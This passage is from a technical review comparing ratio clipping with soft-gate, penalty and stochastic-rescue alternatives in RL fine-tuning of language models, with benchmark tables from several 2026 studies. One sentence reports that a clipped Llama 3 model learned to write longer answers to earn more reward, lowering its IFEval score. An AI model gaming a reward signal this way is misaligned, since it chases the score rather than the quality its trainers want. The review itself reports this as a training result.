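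*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) applied this penalty to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and reused each batch up to 16 times. GRPO learned faster at first but became unstable at around eight uses and collapsed by 16 in most configurations. The penalty delayed the instability, but two of the three base models trained with it also broke down at 16 uses. Final accuracy was similar overall, though GRPO scored higher on GSM8K for two of the three base models. When each batch is used for a single update, all ratios are 1 and the two methods are identical.

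The penalty did better than clipping when Çağatan and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on human preferences. With clipping, the model learned to write longer answers to earn more reward. Its score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, fell from 59.6 to 47.0, compared with 55.6 for the penalty. Part of this benefit may come from slower learning, because the penalty weakens the update on a token before it reaches the edge of the clipping range. A lower learning rate might have helped clipping too.

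The penalty can become very large for rare tokens. If a token from a correct response rises from a probability of 0.00001 to 0.001, its ratio is 100 and its weight at ε = 0.2 is −494, although its probability has changed by less than 0.001. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 changes by 0.19, yet its ratio of 0.81 is still inside the band.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, therefore measure the change in probability instead of the ratio. They multiply SPO's penalty by π_old, and the weight becomes

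The soft gate equals 1 − |π − π_old|/δ when the update moves the token's probability π further from π_old, and 1 + |π − π_old|/δ when the update moves it back toward π_old.

With a limit δ of 0.15, the rare token keeps a weight of 0.99. If the common token came from a wrong response, its weight is −0.27, which pushes its probability back up.

They compared this method, DRPO, with GRPO, SPO, unclipped training and a hard cut-off on the change in probability, in six settings with models of up to 35 billion parameters. DRPO matched or exceeded the best baseline in all six. GRPO and SPO were generally unstable, so a smooth penalty on the ratio was not enough to stabilize training. Unclipped training did well in some settings, but its accuracy fell in three, from 25% to 17% in the worst case.

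A variant that kept the hard method's full gradient inside the limit and applied DRPO's pull only outside it performed about as well as DRPO. The gain therefore seems to come from pulling back tokens outside the limit, and the smooth weighting inside it added little.

### Probability smoothing does not brake

Dwyer, Sobey and Chapman (2026), in *It's Not You, It's Clipping*, object that sigmoid gates saturate. At extreme ratios their slope approaches zero, so the gradient vanishes in the same places where the clip blocks it. Their method, PSPO, mixes the current probability with the old one, which replaces r with

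(1 − α) · r + α.

The slope of this line is 1 − α, so at α = 0.2 every token has a gradient weight of 0.8, whatever its ratio.

The formula implies that PSPO does not weaken updates as the policy moves away from the old one. Its gradient is the unclipped gradient times a constant. Under plain gradient descent, this is the same as unclipped training with a lower learning rate, and Adam largely cancels the constant. Dwyer and colleagues reject this reading because the constant comes from mixing two probability distributions, but the mixture appears only in the objective, which affects training only through its gradient. They also criticize sigmoid gates for saturating, but a sigmoid gate needs to saturate to weaken updates far from the old policy.

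Their experiments are still informative, because they searched the settings of every method and used three seeds. The figures are accuracies in percent on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Model and training data | Clip | One pass per batch, no clip | SAPO | PSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 54.1 / 43.0 | 56.0 / 42.6 | 31.8 / 36.2 | 53.0 / 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, both sets | 49.4 / 34.4 | 54.1 / 36.2 | 50.3 / 34.5 | 50.9 / 37.5 |
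| Qwen2.5-1.5B, both sets | 73.7 / 45.9 | 75.4 / 48.0 | – | 73.8 / 50.0 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B, both sets | 70.3 / 52.3 | 78.4 / 58.3 | 79.2 / 59.3 | 79.9 / 59.6 |

PSPO and SAPO clearly beat the clip on the model with earlier maths training, but SAPO did far worse than the clip in the first row. Using each batch for a single pass, which keeps every ratio at 1, beat the clip in seven of the eight comparisons, but it requires fresh responses for every update. In an exploratory run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the single-pass method ended at 0% on MATH, compared with 53.6% for the clip and 55.8% for PSPO.

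### Letting some blocked tokens back in

*Clipping Bottleneck* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested which part of the clip matters most by multiplying each ratio by random noise between 0.8 and 1.2. Training collapsed when the noise affected both the size of the update and the decision whether to block the token. When the noise affected only the size, accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems rose from about 37% to about 40%. Further tests traced the gain to blocked tokens that the noise had moved back inside the band.

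Their method, near-boundary stochastic rescue, keeps only this effect:

1. If a token's ratio is inside the band, treat it as usual.
2. If the clip would block it, multiply the ratio by a random number between 0.9 and 1.1.
3. If the result is inside the band, use it and let the gradient through. Otherwise, block the token.

With an upper edge of 1.2, a token's average gradient weight is 0.475 just outside the edge, 0.28 at r = 1.25 (where the token gets through in 30% of draws), and zero from r = 1.33. On average, the method is therefore a softer clip, though the weight still drops by about half at the edge.

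The rescue raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 37.3% to 43.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model, and from 54.2% to 58.7% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the baseline was GSPO. On a 7-billion-parameter model, three runs per method gave these averages and standard deviations:

| Method | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Hard clip | 35.8 ± 1.2% |
| Gradient fades smoothly outside the band (three versions) | 37.7 ± 2.1% to 39.0 ± 1.6% |
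| Random rescue | 40.8 ± 1.6% |

The lead over the hard clip is clear, but the lead over the best smooth version is only 1.8 points, too small to show from three runs that randomness itself helps. The comparison also lacks a hard clip with a slightly wider band, which would let many of the same tokens through.

### Where the hard clip does better

In *ARLArena*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B as a multi-turn agent in a household simulation (ALFWorld), an online shop (WebShop) and the puzzle game Sokoban, as well as on maths problems with tools. They ran each method with its default settings, then searched for better settings. CISPO, another soft method in the table, limits the weight of ∇log π instead of setting it to zero. The figures are success rates in percent, except in the last column, which averages eight scores across all the tasks.

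| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (clips tokens) | 62.4 | 57.7 | 83.9 | 46.2 |
| GSPO (clips responses) | 78.6 | 72.5 | 82.2 | 52.3 |
| SAPO | 25.2 | 52.1 | 30.3 | 32.2 |
| CISPO | 54.4 | 54.7 | 26.0 | 34.0 |

In ALFWorld, both soft methods initially learned faster than the clipped ones but collapsed at around step 130. During SAPO's collapse, the tokens outside the usual band came mostly from failed attempts and had low ratios. Clipping blocks the gradient from these tokens, while a gate with a sharpness of 1 keeps at least 79% of it, which may explain the collapse. The Qwen team's own test also fits this explanation, since training was least stable when the gate reduced the gradient from tokens with negative advantages the least.

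Wang and colleagues then excluded every response with a negative advantage and a low average ratio. Restoring a hard cutoff for these responses alone was enough to prevent the collapse. Success in ALFWorld rose from 25.2% to 76.9% for SAPO and from 54.4% to 78.9% for CISPO, about the level of GSPO.

Raising the gate's sharpness from 1 to 2 lowered success by 9.9 points, and raising it to 3 lowered success by another 9.2, even though a sharper gate should also have helped. At a sharpness of 3, the gate still leaves 92% of the gradient at r = 0.8, so these tests provide little evidence about sharpness values near 10. A sharper gate also weakens the gradients that bring tokens back toward r = 1, which may explain the drop in success.

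Theoretical support for clipping is limited. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes the benefits of clipping as poorly understood. The paper bounds the number of samples that a simplified, clipped version of PPO needs to learn a nearly optimal policy, provided that training nearly solves the problem for each batch.

### Few comparisons tuned both sides

| Comparison | Settings of the soft method | Settings of the clip | Result |
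|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Small changes in sharpness | Taken from the GSPO paper | Gate better |
| Denisov and colleagues | Several sharpness values | ε = 0.2 only | Mixed |
| Çağatan and colleagues, Llama 3 | Same as the clip | Repository defaults | Penalty better on most tests |
| Yao and colleagues | One fixed value | Values from earlier work | DRPO best or equal |
| Yang and colleagues | Rescue range of 0.1 | Same as with rescue | Rescue better |
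| Dwyer and colleagues | Grid search | Grid search | Depends on the model |
| Wang and colleagues | Defaults, then search | Defaults, then search | Clip better |

Most of the clear wins for soft methods come from comparisons without a tuned clip range. The results are especially hard to interpret when the clipped baseline collapses, because a narrower clip range, a lower learning rate or fewer updates per batch might have prevented the collapse.

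The sigmoid gate had no consistent advantage in the two studies that searched for good settings for both the gate and the clip. It beat the clip by 9 points on GSM8K with the maths-trained model, was about level with it in one setting for the smallest model and lost by 22 points in another. It lost by a wide margin in the agent tasks. Neither study establishes how well a well-tuned gate would perform, because the agent study reports sharpness values only up to 3 and the other study limited responses to 128 tokens.

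Two narrower modifications have better evidence. Admitting some tokens just outside the clipping band helped in models of three sizes, and pulling tokens back according to their change in probability worked in all six settings tested. Both methods still strongly limit large changes, unlike a sigmoid gate with a sharpness of 1.
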